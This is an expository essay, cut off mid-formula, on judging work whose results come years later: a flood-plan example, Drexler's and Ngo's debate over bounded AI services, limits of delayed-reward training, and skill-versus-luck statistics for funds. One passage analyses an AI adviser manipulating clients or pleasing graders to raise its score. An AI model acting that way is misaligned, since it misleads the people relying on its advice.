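# Tasks whose success is revealed only years later or never observed

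## Late, noisy and unobservable results

Strategy, research, investment and policy work usually ends well before anyone can tell whether it was any good. When a ministry settles on an energy policy or a pension fund picks its managers for the next decade, somebody has to judge the choice now, from what is written down. People and organisations have long faced this difficulty, and it has become a practical problem for AI developers too, who train their systems by grading the output.

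Suppose a coastal city asks an adviser how to protect itself from flooding over the next twenty years. The adviser, a person or an AI system, writes a memo recommending that the city raise certain levees, build a gate across an inlet, and leave one low-lying district undefended after buying out its residents. The city's engineers read and grade the memo the day it arrives. The grade affects the adviser's fee or, if the adviser is an AI system, how its developers adjust it. The city will not know how good the plan was until around 2046, and it may never know.

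*Completion* is the moment the adviser hands in the memo. The *outcome* is the late result the city wanted the memo for, such as lives and homes saved. The *verdict delay* is the time from completion until someone can observe the outcome. An *episode* is one graded run of a task, from instruction to completion. A grade given at completion can't be based on the outcome, so it has to be based on a *proxy*, which is anything measurable at or soon after completion that stands in for the outcome. The engineers' opinion of the reasoning, how accurately the memo's flood model reproduces past storms, and the council's vote on the plan are all proxies.

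Verdict delay does not depend on how long the work takes, so making an AI adviser faster or letting it work longer does not change the delay. An AI system might write the flood memo in an hour, and the delay would still be twenty years. A team of engineers might spend two years designing a computer chip and learn whether it works within a day of switching it on.

### What a storm can and cannot settle

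New Orleans offers a real counterpart to the memo. GAO, the audit office of Congress, describes the history in its 2005 testimony to the US Senate, *Army Corps of Engineers*. In the early 1960s the Corps, which builds federal flood defences, had two plans for keeping hurricane surges out of the city. The barrier plan put gates and barriers at two passes into Lake Pontchartrain, with lakefront levees of 9.3 to 13.5 feet. The high-level plan had no barriers and raised the levees to between 16 and 18.5 feet. The Corps preferred the barrier plan, which it believed would be cheaper and quicker to build, and Congress authorised the project in 1965. Local and environmental groups fought it. In December 1977 a court stopped work on the barriers until the Corps produced a new environmental study, and in the mid-1980s the Corps recommended switching to the high-level plan, which it expected to protect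 the city equally well.

Hurricane Katrina breached the defences in August 2005, roughly twenty years after that recommendation. In November the Corps told GAO that it was too soon to say whether the change of design had affected the breaches, and its examination of the existing levees did not include the investigations that could answer the question. Early forensic reports had found several causes of failure, including seepage and erosion by water flowing over the levees. The testimony came only ten weeks after the storm, so its account of the levees is preliminary. Even after the flood, judging the recommendation required working out what the barriers would have done in the same storm.

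The Corps designed the project for a hurricane that might strike that coast once in 200 to 300 years, so the storm might never have come. If the chance of such a hurricane is the same every year, the chance of at least one in twenty years is 1 − (1 − 1/200)^20, or about 9.5%, for the 200-year storm, and about 6.5% for the 300-year storm. There is therefore a more than 90% chance that the storm a plan like this was designed for won't come in its first twenty years. Smaller storms test parts of the plan, but otherwise those years don't show whether it was good or bad.

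### Four kinds of task

Tasks with late results differ in what waiting would buy.

Sometimes the outcome is late but clear, as with a drug's effect on survival. Investigators randomly assign patients to the drug or the standard treatment and count the deaths in each group. Death is an unambiguous outcome, and with enough patients the investigators can estimate how much of the difference might be due to chance. The main drawback is the wait, which may be five or ten years. Parts of a flood memo have similarly late but clear outcomes. The designers of the New Orleans project expected to finish in 1978 for $85 million. By early 2005 the Corps expected to finish in 2015 for about $738 million. GAO attributed much of the increase to inflation and changes in the project's scope, so the higher cost is harder to interpret than the missed date.

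An investment fund's results come late and depend partly on luck. After ten years investors know the fund's exact return, but it may still be unclear how much of it came from the manager's judgement, so the return is a poor measure of the manager's work. Similarly, two decades with little flooding on the coast can make a flood adviser's work look better than it was.

The value of other work depends on a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the work had not been done or had been done differently. Suppose a big storm does arrive and the streets stay dry. The plan's value depends on how much damage the same storm would have done under the old defences or a rival plan, which nobody can observe. A drug trial can use a control group to estimate the missing outcome, but a city has only one coastline and therefore no control group.

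Finally, some work can never be checked. No event will show whether a philosophical argument is right, and a forecast about the year 3000 will resolve too late for anyone who might have used it. Even the flood memo is partly like this. Writing it means weighing the safety of people who will live in the city in 2046 against the taxes of people who live there today, and no storm will show whether the balance was right.

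So one memo can contain claims of every kind, and a grader who asks only "was it right?" is asking several questions at once.

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman anticipated much of this list in 1986, when they answered economists who held that experience teaches people to decide well. They replied that learning needs accurate and immediate feedback about which response suits which situation, and that managers, entrepreneurs and politicians often lack it for four reasons: outcomes come late and are hard to trace to a particular action; variability in the environment makes feedback unreliable, especially where improbable events matter; there is often no information about what another decision would have led to; and most important decisions are unique. They did not measure how often the conditions for learning fail, but their first three reasons closely match lateness, luck and the missing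 counterfactual. The fourth, uniqueness, can make learning harder in any kind of task. A city commits itself to a flood plan perhaps once in a generation. An AI system could write memos for a thousand cities in an afternoon, so its decisions would no longer be unique, but the results would take just as long to arrive.

### AI services that stop when the work is handed in

The delay matters for one influential picture of advanced AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) proposed thinking of advanced AI as a large collection of services rather than a single agent with goals for the future of the world. Each service delivers "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". His standard example is machine translation, where the task ends when the system produces the translated text, and a bilingual reader can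 grade the result on the spot. A system that writes flood memos fits the same definition, since it receives a request and a computing budget, delivers a document and stops, but no reader can grade its memo on the spot.

Drexler argues that a service can be very intelligent and work on long-term problems without acquiring long-term goals of its own. He thinks essentially all practical tasks have, or can have, natural limits of scope and duration. In biomedical research, for instance, different systems could do different jobs, such as developing techniques, running experiments, modelling biological systems and allocating money.

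Drexler intends these limits as a safety measure against unwanted side effects. If a system's objective is bounded in space, time and scope, remote and long-term effects "contribute no value" to it, so optimisation doesn't push the system to cause them. But the purpose of the flood memo is a remote effect, a dry city in 2046. If the system's objective ends on the day the memo is delivered, that effect contributes no value to it either, except through whatever proxy the graders use instead.

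Drexler's account of planning partly fills the gap. An AI design service would generate candidate designs, simulate them and score them against the client's requirements, and experience with the finished products would inform later designs. Levees can be simulated, but experience of how they perform in use would not be available for twenty years. For strategic decisions, where he grants that "criteria may be ambiguous", he would have AI systems offer several options with their costs, benefits and risks, and leave the choice to people, who can revise the strategy as circumstances change. Revision helps, since the city can look again in 2031, but whoever makes the initial choice must still recognise a good twenty-year plan by reading it.

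Drexler also warned that optimising an adviser for results gives it a reason to manipulate the client, because advice produces results only if the client follows it. Suppose a city council has a 40% chance of adopting a blunt memo that would save $100 million, and a 90% chance of adopting a more agreeable one that would save $60 million. Scoring by expected results gives the blunt memo $40 million and the agreeable one $54 million. Drexler's remedy is to score the results *conditional on the client's accepting the advice*, which gives $100 million and $60 million. Persuasive wording that leaves the plan unchanged would raise the first score but not affect the second.

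The remedy seems right as far as it goes, but it relies on the $100 million and $60 million figures, which nobody has on delivery day. Somebody must estimate them, and if the estimate is based on how convincing the memo sounds, the result again depends on the memo's appeal. Drexler expected a similar problem in the market. He wrote that where developers compete and success is measured by demand, the most appealing advice will often be harmful.

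Ngo (2019), a researcher in AI safety, summarised the model in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* after several conversations with Drexler. He described each service as "myopic", meaning that it concentrates on "current episodic performance" and does not try to maximise anything over the whole future. He found it plausible that services would take over most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system could do nearly all of them, but he had doubts about the step beyond that.

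One doubt, raised by Ngo, is that many complex tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his comments on Drexler's ideas, he had to keep updating an overall impression of them, and he could not see how separate services would share such an impression. Something must also combine the services, and he thought this overseer would probably need "arbitrarily long episodes" to carry out and monitor complex plans. He guessed that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services, in which case they would disagree about whether such a system could compete with a unified one. His overall objection was that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into anything competitive.

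Dividing up the flood memo task helps less than either side of this dispute might suggest. One service could model storm surges and another could estimate building costs, and the engineers could check much of that work soon. But the judgement that the city should raise its levees and forgo the gate would still take twenty years to check, however small the other pieces get. Longer episodes would deal with the delay in principle, because an episode that ran until 2046 would include the outcome. But the system's grade would then depend on everything that happened in the meantime, and Drexler wanted to keep that kind of long reach out of services. It is also hard to know what such delayed rewards would do to an AI system's goals.

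Ngo also worried about the people who are supposed to choose. He argued that once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI system's strategic advice, the company has no reason to keep the chief executive, and its narrow systems may merge into one with an open-ended goal such as "maximise shareholder value". Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous. Drexler's report, however, predicts that senior decision makers will choose to keep their authority. Neither text includes a test of its prediction on any organisation or AI system. Much seems to depend on whether people can tell good long-range advice from bad when they receive it, because an executive who can't do that adds little by staying in charge.

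The city's engineers are in that position. They must grade the memo when it is completed, but how can that grade bear on what happens by 2046? And must the proxies they rely on reward the wrong things, teaching an adviser who works for the grade to please the engineers at the city's expense?

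## Why waiting years for results cannot train a system directly

The city's engineers could wait until 2046 and grade the memo on what had happened to the city. This would merely be slow for a single memo, but it fails as a way of training an AI system, because training takes many rounds of attempts and each round builds on the results of the one before.

### The loop and the wait

*Outcome-based training* means adjusting a system according to the results of its work. AI developers usually do this with reinforcement learning, a form of automated trial and error. The system attempts a task, with some randomness in its choices so that attempts differ. A program or a person observes the result and gives it a numerical score, the reward. The training software then changes the system's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make choices from well-rewarded attempts more likely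 and those from badly rewarded attempts less likely. The adjusted system tries again, and this new attempt matters because the system now behaves differently and makes mistakes that its earlier version never made.

A system can't be rewarded for an attempt until the verdict delay has passed. For a maths problem with a known answer, the delay is a fraction of a second. If each adjustment has to wait five years for a result, 1,000 successive adjustments take 5,000 years.

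Running many tasks at once produces more results but doesn't shorten the wait for them. If a developer starts a system on 100,000 five-year tasks on the same day, all the results arrive five years later and come from the same version of the system. The developer can use that batch to make many small parameter changes, but must wait another five years to find out how the changed system performs. Starting a new batch every week helps more, because results arrive weekly after the first five years. If the developer adjusts the system after each batch, the thousandth adjustment comes after about 24 years. But only four complete loops of attempt, result and adjustment fit into that time, and each result may come from a version 260 adjustments old.

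Developers already struggle with waits of half a day. *KLong* (2026) describes training AI agents on tasks that can take more than 12 hours, and calls it infeasible to train on complete runs from the start. It instead begins with a short time limit and raises it in stages. The delay there comes from doing the task, not from waiting for its result, but both hold up the next adjustment to the system, and five years is about 3,650 times as long as 12 hours.

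By the time a five-year result arrives, the system that produced it will probably be obsolete. The research institute Epoch AI tracks which language model leads its capabilities index. In 2026 it counted 17 leaders from February 2024 through June 2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. At that pace, the lead would change about 37 times in five years. Epoch AI counts any rise in the estimated score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, and a model may stay in use after it loses the lead. But the longest lead in the data, GPT-4's, lasted only 352 days.

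The late results might still be useful for training a successor. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a thesis, argues that software can eventually credit a late reward to the right step, so the delay mainly affects performance during learning. That is a small problem when a short learning phase precedes a long period of use, but with five-year results, the learning phase would outlast the system.

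How much harm a delay does also depends on how many decisions the system makes while it waits. *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems* (Mann, Gowal and colleagues, 2018) considers an online bookshop that wants to recommend ebooks customers will finish within 90 days. The paper measures *regret*, the extra error a forecaster makes compared with the best fixed forecaster in hindsight. If the books come from a fixed mix, regret grows with D + N, where D is the delay, counted in predictions, and N is the number of different books. If new books keep arriving and each gets a burst of attention, regret can grow with D × N. With a delay of 100 predictions and 50 books, D + N is 150 and D × N is 5,000. An AI adviser that wrote 1,000 memos a day would write about 1.8 million before its first five-year result came in.

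### A small advantage takes thousands of results

Suppose the results do arrive. Many good strategies will have failed through bad luck and many poor ones will have succeeded, so telling them apart takes a large sample. Take two strategies with success rates p₁ and p₂. The standard formula for the number of cases needed of each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from 95% confidence, which limits the chance of announcing a difference between equally good strategies to 5%. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For success rates of 52% and 50%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4996 / 0.0004, or about 9,800 cases of each strategy. A strategy that succeeds 60% of the time would need only about 385 cases to stand out from one that succeeds 50% of the time. But an adviser that is already competent improves mostly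 by small steps, and halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample. (The same arithmetic makes investors' track records hard to interpret.)

The formula assumes that the cases are independent. But five-year business strategies launched in the same month all face the same recession, and flood plans along one coast face the same storms. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) shows that if every pair of parallel attempts has a correlation of ρ, any number of them is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent attempts. At a correlation of 0.05, the developer's 100,000 simultaneous tasks would be equivalent to about 20 independent ones. Comparing two strategies over the same years removes some of this shared luck, since a recession hurts both. It doesn't remove luck that favours one of them, such as a run of years with few storms, which makes the cheaper flood plan look better than it is.

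### One result for many decisions

The flood memo contains hundreds of choices about storm models, levee heights, costs and which district to leave undefended. If the city stays dry, that result doesn't show which of those choices helped. Researchers call the problem of working out which earlier actions caused a later result *credit assignment*.

One common training method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), does little to distinguish useful steps from useless ones. It runs the same task several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each run's reward, and applies the difference to every step of the run. If half the runs succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, each step in a successful run gets +0.5, including the mistakes. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Outcomes to Actions* that this can reinforce useless actions. They add that a good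 early step receives a different reward each time depending on what the system does later, and that the resulting noise can grow exponentially with the number of steps. In their experiments, GRPO was stable on short interactions but became unstable on longer ones. *SOLAR-RL* (2026) reports that on phone-control tasks of 14 or more steps, GRPO with a single reward at the end stopped improving after about 200 training updates, while a method that went back and credited individual steps kept improving.

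Those failures might come from a crude method or from a real lack of information in the final reward. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied the second possibility mathematically. In their setting a system explores by acting and sees one reward per episode, the sum of hidden rewards for each step. They constructed an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal strategy within about

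C × d × H³ / ε²

episodes, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. H is the horizon, meaning the number of steps in an episode, and ε is the acceptable shortfall from the best strategy on a scale from 0 to 1. The quantity d measures how complicated the possible reward and value functions are. C, the "coverability", is low when one broad spread of experience would include the situations and actions that any candidate strategy leads to. Doubling the number of steps therefore multiplies the episodes by eight. With a reward at every step, the comparable bound is smaller only by a factor of about H, so under these conditions a single final reward is nearly as good. The proof also assumes that the system's model is flexible enough to represent the true rewards and values.

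H counts steps, so a ten-step plan has the same H whether its result takes an hour or two decades. But the algorithm chooses each round's strategy using the results of all earlier rounds, so the rounds must run one after another. Episodes within a round can run in parallel, which leaves about C × d × H² / ε² rounds to run in sequence. With ten steps, a shortfall of 0.1, and C and d both set to 1, that is 10,000 rounds, or 50,000 years at five years a round. The bound describes how much experience is enough, and less might do, but each round would still have to wait for the results of the one before it.

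Chen and colleagues also found problems where having only a final reward makes learning much harder. These problems have just two steps, and the system already knows how its actions change the situation. Existing algorithms need about d²/ε² episodes when there is a reward at each step, but with only the final reward, any algorithm needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially in d. Even a short task can therefore take too many episodes to learn when its result depends on many features at once in an awkward way.

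Three of the same four researchers had reached a more encouraging result a few months earlier. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, looked at learning from records that already exist, each with a known total reward. Their method uses half the records to fit a reward for every step, choosing the step rewards so that they add up as closely as possible to the known totals. It then uses the fitted rewards to label the steps in the other half, and any algorithm designed for step-by-step rewards can take over from there. The extra error is at most proportional to

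H^(3/2) × √(C′ × log(|R|/δ) / n)

where n is the number of records, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the allowed chance of failure. C′ compares the new system with the one that produced the records. It is the largest ratio, over all situations and actions, between how often the new system would act that way and how often the old one did. They conclude that final results are statistically no harder to learn from than step-by-step rewards, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the horizon, and that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms.

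C′ also determines whether a successor can learn from an obsolete system's results. Suppose the old adviser recommended buying out residents in 1% of cases of a certain kind, and the new one would do so in 50%. C′ is then at least 50, and the guarantee requires 50 times as many records as it would if the two systems behaved alike. If the old adviser never proposed an option, its records give no guarantee about that option, so the better a new system is at finding plans nobody had considered, the less it can learn from old results.

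Emadi argues that the equivalence breaks down in long processes where every step must be right. A process of 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of being correct, succeeds only about 37% of the time. The final result also contains less information about an early step with each step that follows, shrinking by a constant factor each time. In Emadi's example of a 50-stage chip factory, if each stage preserves 85% of the signal, 10,000 test wafers are enough to evaluate the last 47 stages or so, but not the first few. Doubling the number of wafers adds only about four stages. If each stage preserves 90%, 10,000 wafers are enough to evaluate 72 stages, so testing at the end suffices. Emadi says that Jia and colleagues' result doesn't apply in this setting because their coverage measure grows exponentially with the number of steps.

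So the two results hold under different conditions. A line of levees with one gap is closer to Emadi's case, and a portfolio of separate investments is closer to Jia and colleagues'. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, reports that on 20-step reasoning chains, feedback on the answer alone required about 6.7 times as many examples as feedback on each step, and describes this as compatible with Jia and colleagues' result. Needing that many more examples would be tolerable if results came quickly, but all of these results concern the number of cases needed, and none shortens the wait for a case to finish.

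### Results from a world that has changed

A result from 2046 will show how the memo's plan performed under the storms, sea levels, building costs and population of 2026 to 2046, but the adviser of 2046 will be writing for the two decades after that. If each year had a 5% chance of a change that reverses which of two strategies is better, the chance of no such change would be 77% over five years and 36% over twenty.

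Drift makes the sampling problem worse because reducing noise usually means collecting more cases, which takes time. If organisations tried each of two strategies 1,000 times a year, they would need almost ten years to start 9,800 cases of each. The last five-year results would arrive nearly fifteen years after the first decisions, and the average would mix cases from quite different conditions. *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations* (2020) raises a similar concern about standard algorithms for delayed feedback, which wait for enough results before they learn anything.

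### Ways round the wait

All this rules out direct trial and error on outcomes that take years, but a system might still learn about long-run results by other means, as people do. City planners, for example, learn their job without building many cities.

A system can learn to estimate the final result from an early position, much as a chess player judges a game before it ends. Mann and colleagues did this for their bookshop with two models. One predicts how far a customer will have read after a day, and the other uses that page to predict whether the customer will finish. The first model can learn about a new book overnight. The second has to wait 90 days for its data, but what it learns applies to every book. This brings the penalty for the delay back from D × N to roughly D + N, provided that the book affects the chance of finishing only through the early reading. In a simulation with a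 delay of 100 predictions, the two-part forecaster beat one that predicted the final result directly on the hardest sequences of items, even when a quarter of the early signals were random. It usually did worse when all the signals were random.

The link between the early signal and the outcome must also stay stable. Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023) proved in *Delayed Bandits* that early signals bring no improvement if that link can shift arbitrarily. If it is stable, early signals help when there are fewer possible signals than rounds of delay. A levee inspection in 2031 could therefore stand in for the losses in 2046 only if somebody already knows how levee condition affects losses, and if rising seas don't change that relation. Estimates learned only from final results can also be useless for early steps. Emadi cites experiments by Kazemnejad and colleagues in which such estimates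 were almost the same whatever the early steps had been.

Another approach is to train on short tasks and hope that the skill carries over to long ones. *h1* (2025) analyses a simplified model in which a long task is a chain of steps. If a system gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes a 5-step chain in 33% of attempts and a 20-step chain in about 1%, so early in training the long chain provides almost no successes to learn from. Starting with short chains and lengthening them requires exponentially fewer samples than starting at full length with a single final reward. The analysis assumes that long tasks consist of the same kinds of step as short ones. That seems plausible for estimating costs or modelling a storm surge, but is much less clear for deciding how much a city should spend now against a flood that may never come. Directly testing whether the skill had carried over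 to that decision would itself take twenty years.

Finally, language models learn from text by people who waited for the results, including histories, engineering reports and officials' memoirs. The delay is already over, as it is when developers train a system on past events with known results. A simulator avoids the delay by running the years in software. Learning from text depends on the writers having recorded what happened, traced it to the right causes, and lived in a world enough like the one the system will face. A model trained to predict text also picks up the writers' hindsight and mistakes. It can't learn what they never found out, such as whether the barrier plan would have saved New Orleans.

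## Telling skill from luck in investing and forecasting

Unlike the flood adviser, fund managers and forecasters produce a long series of results that outsiders can score. Researchers in both fields have worked out how much can be learned about a person's skill from such a record, and for investors it is usually very little.

### How long a track record has to be

A fund's *excess return* is its return minus that of a benchmark, a passive portfolio with similar risks that anybody could have bought. Suppose a manager's yearly excess return averages 2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The *information ratio* is the average divided by the standard deviation, here 0.5, and measures the manager's advantage relative to the noise.

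Averaging over T years shrinks the noise to σ/√T, where σ is the yearly standard deviation. If the manager had no skill, the average would stay within 1.96 × σ/√T of zero 95% of the time. An average excess return of μ passes that limit when μ > 1.96 × σ/√T, and rearranging gives

T > (1.96 / information ratio)²

With a ratio of 0.5 this takes about 15 years, and with 0.3 about 43 years. But a manager whose true ratio is 0.5 has only an even chance of passing the test after 15 years. Raising that chance to 80% means replacing 1.96 with 2.8 (the same 1.96 + 0.84 as in the formula for comparing two strategies), which lengthens the waits to 31 and 87 years.

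Looking at the results more often barely helps. López de Prado (2017), in *The Sharp Razor*, presents a formula that he and Bailey derived for the *minimum track record length*. It uses the Sharpe ratio, which measures a fund's return above that of a safe asset, again divided by its standard deviation:

Minimum length = 1 + [1 − γ₃ × SR + (γ₄ − 1)/4 × SR²] × [z / (SR − SR*)]²

SR is the observed ratio per period, SR* is the ratio the fund has to beat, and the length is in periods. For 95% confidence, z is 1.645 instead of 1.96 because the test is only for whether the fund is better than SR*, not for a difference in either direction. A fund with an annual ratio of 0.5 needs 11.02 years of monthly returns to show that its true ratio is above zero. Daily returns provide twenty times as much data but reduce the time needed by only about ten weeks, to 10.83 years.

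The other two symbols describe the shape of the returns. Skewness, γ₃, is negative when large losses are more common than equally large gains, and kurtosis, γ₄, is above 3 when extreme results are more common than under a bell curve. Negative skewness and high kurtosis both lengthen the track record needed to show skill. López de Prado's example is a fund with a high annual Sharpe ratio of 1.59 over two years. If its returns followed a bell curve, the confidence that its true ratio was above zero would be 98.2%. With the fund's actual skewness of −2.4 and kurtosis of 10.2, it is 91.3%, and the record would need a third year to pass 95%.

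Selling insurance against rare disasters has this shape, with small, steady gains until a disaster comes. Leaving a district undefended against storms has it too, because it saves money every year until a storm hits. The correction can be too small in such cases, since the formula estimates skewness from the record, and a record without a disaster doesn't show how bad one would be.

Showing that a fund is better than another decent fund is much harder than showing that it is better than nothing. López de Prado applied the formula to indices of hedge fund styles from 2000 to 2011. One style, with an annual ratio of 0.506, would need 11.4 years to show a true ratio above zero and about 77,000 years to show one above 0.5.

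### The best of many

All this assumes that the investor picked the manager before seeing the results. Suppose 1,024 managers have no skill, and each has a 50% chance of beating the market in any year. About 512 will beat it in the first year, about 256 will do so again in the second, and one can be expected to beat it in all ten years. About eleven can be expected to beat it in at least nine of the ten. An investor who meets only the manager who won all ten years sees a record that any manager chosen in advance would have had a 1 in 1,024 chance of achieving.

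Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for this by raising the bar. Rather than asking whether a ratio is above zero, they ask whether it is above the best that luck would be expected to produce among all the strategies somebody tried. For N independent strategies with no skill and T years of data, that is roughly

SR* = (1/√T) × [0.423 × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(2.718 × N))]

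where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With 45 strategies and five years, the bracket comes to about 2.24 and SR* to 1.0. The investment writer LeCompte reports the same figure from related work by Bailey and others: after someone tries 45 versions of a strategy on five years of data, a ratio of 1.0 is what to expect from the best of them, even if its expected ratio on new data is zero.

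The correction requires N, the number of versions tried, which analysts rarely report. A developer who tests a thousand versions of an AI adviser on the same past decisions and keeps the best one also needs the correction, but knows N.

### How much skill there is among fund managers

Even if no single record is long enough to separate skill from luck, thousands of records together can show how much skill exists. The finance economist Cochrane explains in his teaching notes that if nobody has any skill, funds' average returns should still differ, but only by about σ/√T, where σ is the standard deviation of a fund's returns and T is the number of periods. Any further spread must come from real differences between funds.

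Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, applied this to 3,156 actively managed US stock funds from January 1984 to September 2006. They first estimated each fund's *alpha*, its average return beyond that of a passive portfolio with the same exposure to the market, to small companies and to cheap stocks. They subtracted this alpha from the fund's monthly returns to create funds that behaved like the real ones but had no skill. They then built 10,000 simulated histories from these returns by drawing 273 months at random, with repeats. Each history used the same months for every fund, so funds that tended to rise and fall together still did. Each one shows how the whole industry might have performed by luck alone.

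They compared funds by t-statistic, which is alpha divided by its standard error. The simulated column gives the average over the 10,000 histories. Net returns are what investors received, and gross returns add back the fund's expenses.

| Percentile of funds | Luck alone | Actual, net | Actual, gross |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | −1.71 | −2.84 | −2.19 |
| 50th | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 95th | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
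| 99th | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

After expenses, even the funds at the 95th percentile did slightly worse than luck would predict if every manager could cover costs. Before expenses, both the best and the worst results are more extreme than luck predicts, so some managers seem to add value and others to destroy it. The evidence that some add value is only suggestive, because about 8% of the simulated histories had a 95th percentile at least as high as the real one.

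Fama and French estimate that true alphas before expenses have a standard deviation of about 1.25 percentage points a year, which implies that about one fund in six has a true alpha above 1.25 points. If such a fund's excess return varied by 5 points a year, its information ratio would be 0.25 and it would take 61 years to pass the test. The average fund in the sample had 112 months of data, or about nine years. The researchers could therefore measure the amount of skill in the industry fairly well but could not identify the skilled funds.

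Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010), in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, try to count the skilled funds. They start with each fund's p-value, the probability that a fund with zero alpha would show a result at least as extreme as the fund's. Funds with zero alpha have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while funds with real skill, or a real lack of it, mostly have p-values near 0. They can therefore use the number of high p-values to estimate how many funds have zero alpha, and then how many of those will look good by luck.

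In one of their illustrations, 75% of funds have zero alpha, 23% are unskilled and 2% are skilled. A test at the 10% level gives each zero-alpha fund a 5% chance of appearing skilled, so 3.75% of all funds are lucky winners. The test catches 91% of the skilled funds, or 1.8% of all funds. About two thirds of the apparent winners are therefore lucky, even though a zero-alpha fund rarely passes the test. In *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd list the confusion between a p-value and the chance that an investment really works among the main errors in judging performance.

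The method classed 75.4% of 2,076 US funds from 1975 to 2006 as zero-alpha, 24.0% as unskilled and 0.6% as skilled after expenses. The last figure is too small to distinguish from zero. Before expenses, 9.6% were skilled. The share of skilled funds after expenses had been 14.4% in early 1990. Some skilled funds could still be identified. A portfolio that Barras and colleagues rebuilt each year from the most extreme performers, adjusting for the number of lucky ones, would have beaten its benchmark by 1.45% a year.

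Later work suggests that both methods miss skill. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou, in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, simulated funds with true alphas of plus or minus 2% a year, a large sum over a career, and found that Barras and colleagues' method put 65% of them in the zero-alpha group. Because fund returns are so noisy, failing to detect skill in a fund does not show that it has none.

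Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, found a similar weakness in Fama and French's simulation. The simulation draws calendar months, so a fund with 23 months of history might have only 11 in an artificial history. Short histories produce extreme t-statistics, so the simulation overstates the effect of luck and makes real skill harder to detect. An earlier method by Kosowski and colleagues, which had found many skilled funds, is too lenient and finds outperformers even in groups of simulated funds that contain none. After correcting the simulation, Harvey and Liu conclude that the truth lies between the two methods' results.

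### Skill that investors' returns don't show

A more basic objection is that returns are the wrong measure of skill. In Berk and Green's 2004 model, investors notice a good manager and send money. The manager must then make larger purchases, which push prices up, and invest in less promising ideas. Investors keep adding money until the fund's expected excess return after fees is zero. A brilliant manager and a mediocre one would then give their investors the same expected excess return, but the brilliant one would run a bigger fund.

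Berk and van Binsbergen (2015), in *Measuring skill in the mutual fund industry*, measure skill by *value added*. The Investment Adviser Association's *Measuring Active Managers' Value Added* (2019) describes this as the excess return before fees, multiplied by the money under management. By this measure, a manager who earns an extra 1% on $10 billion, adding $100 million, is more skilled than one who earns an extra 4% on $100 million, adding $4 million. In data on more than 6,000 funds from 1975 to 2011, the average fund added about $3.2 million a year, and differences between funds persisted for up to ten years.

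Fama and French reject most of the model's predictions about returns. If money flowed in and out of funds as the model describes, investors' excess returns after costs should be about zero, but in aggregate they were 0.8 to 1.0 percentage points a year below zero. Fama and French add that all investors together own the market, so before costs one active investor's gain must be another's loss. Barras and colleagues' large zero-alpha group fits the model better, but the quarter of funds that lost money for their investors over long periods doesn't. Value added doesn't conflict with those losses, since a fund can add value before fees and still charge investors more than it adds.

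Berk and van Binsbergen also found that managers' current pay predicts their future performance. If so, investors as a group recognise some skill well before any one manager's record would establish it. Besides past returns, they can consider evidence such as the manager's reasoning and holdings. This is encouraging for anyone who has to grade work early, though a city that builds a levee can't reverse its decision the way investors can by withdrawing their money.

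### The newest records

In *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues examined whether top-performing funds stay on top. Of the 505 US stock funds that ranked in the top quarter in 2021, only 0.4% stayed there every year through 2023, and none did through 2025. The researchers' employer, S&P Dow Jones Indices, has an interest in such results because it sells the indices that passive funds track.

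Chance alone could plausibly produce a result of zero. If rankings were random, about two of the 505 top-quarter funds, or (1/4)⁴ of them, would be expected to stay in the top quarter for four more years, and there would be about a 14% chance that none did. Funds did slightly better than chance on a less demanding test. Of the 1,010 funds in the top half, 7.9% stayed there for all four years, compared with an expected 6.25%. Among funds that invest in large companies, the figure was 4.5%.

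Of the funds in the top quarter in 2023, 33% stayed there in both 2024 and 2025, far more than the 6.25% expected by chance. But over a longer period, funds in the top quarter for 2015–2020 were more likely to finish 2020–2025 in the bottom quarter (31%) than in the top quarter (12%). Among top-quarter funds that buy small companies, 58% fell to the bottom quarter.

The most likely explanation is that funds with similar holdings rise and fall together, since neither pure luck nor stable skill would produce reversals on that scale. Managers who share a style of investing do well together for a few years and then do badly together, so their records are not independent.

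### Scoring forecasts

Skill is easier to tell from luck in forecasting than in investing, because forecasters can answer hundreds of separate questions in a year and other people's trades don't erode their advantage. The usual measure of their accuracy is the *Brier score*. For a yes-or-no question it is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

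The square matters. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but reports p. The forecaster then expects a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

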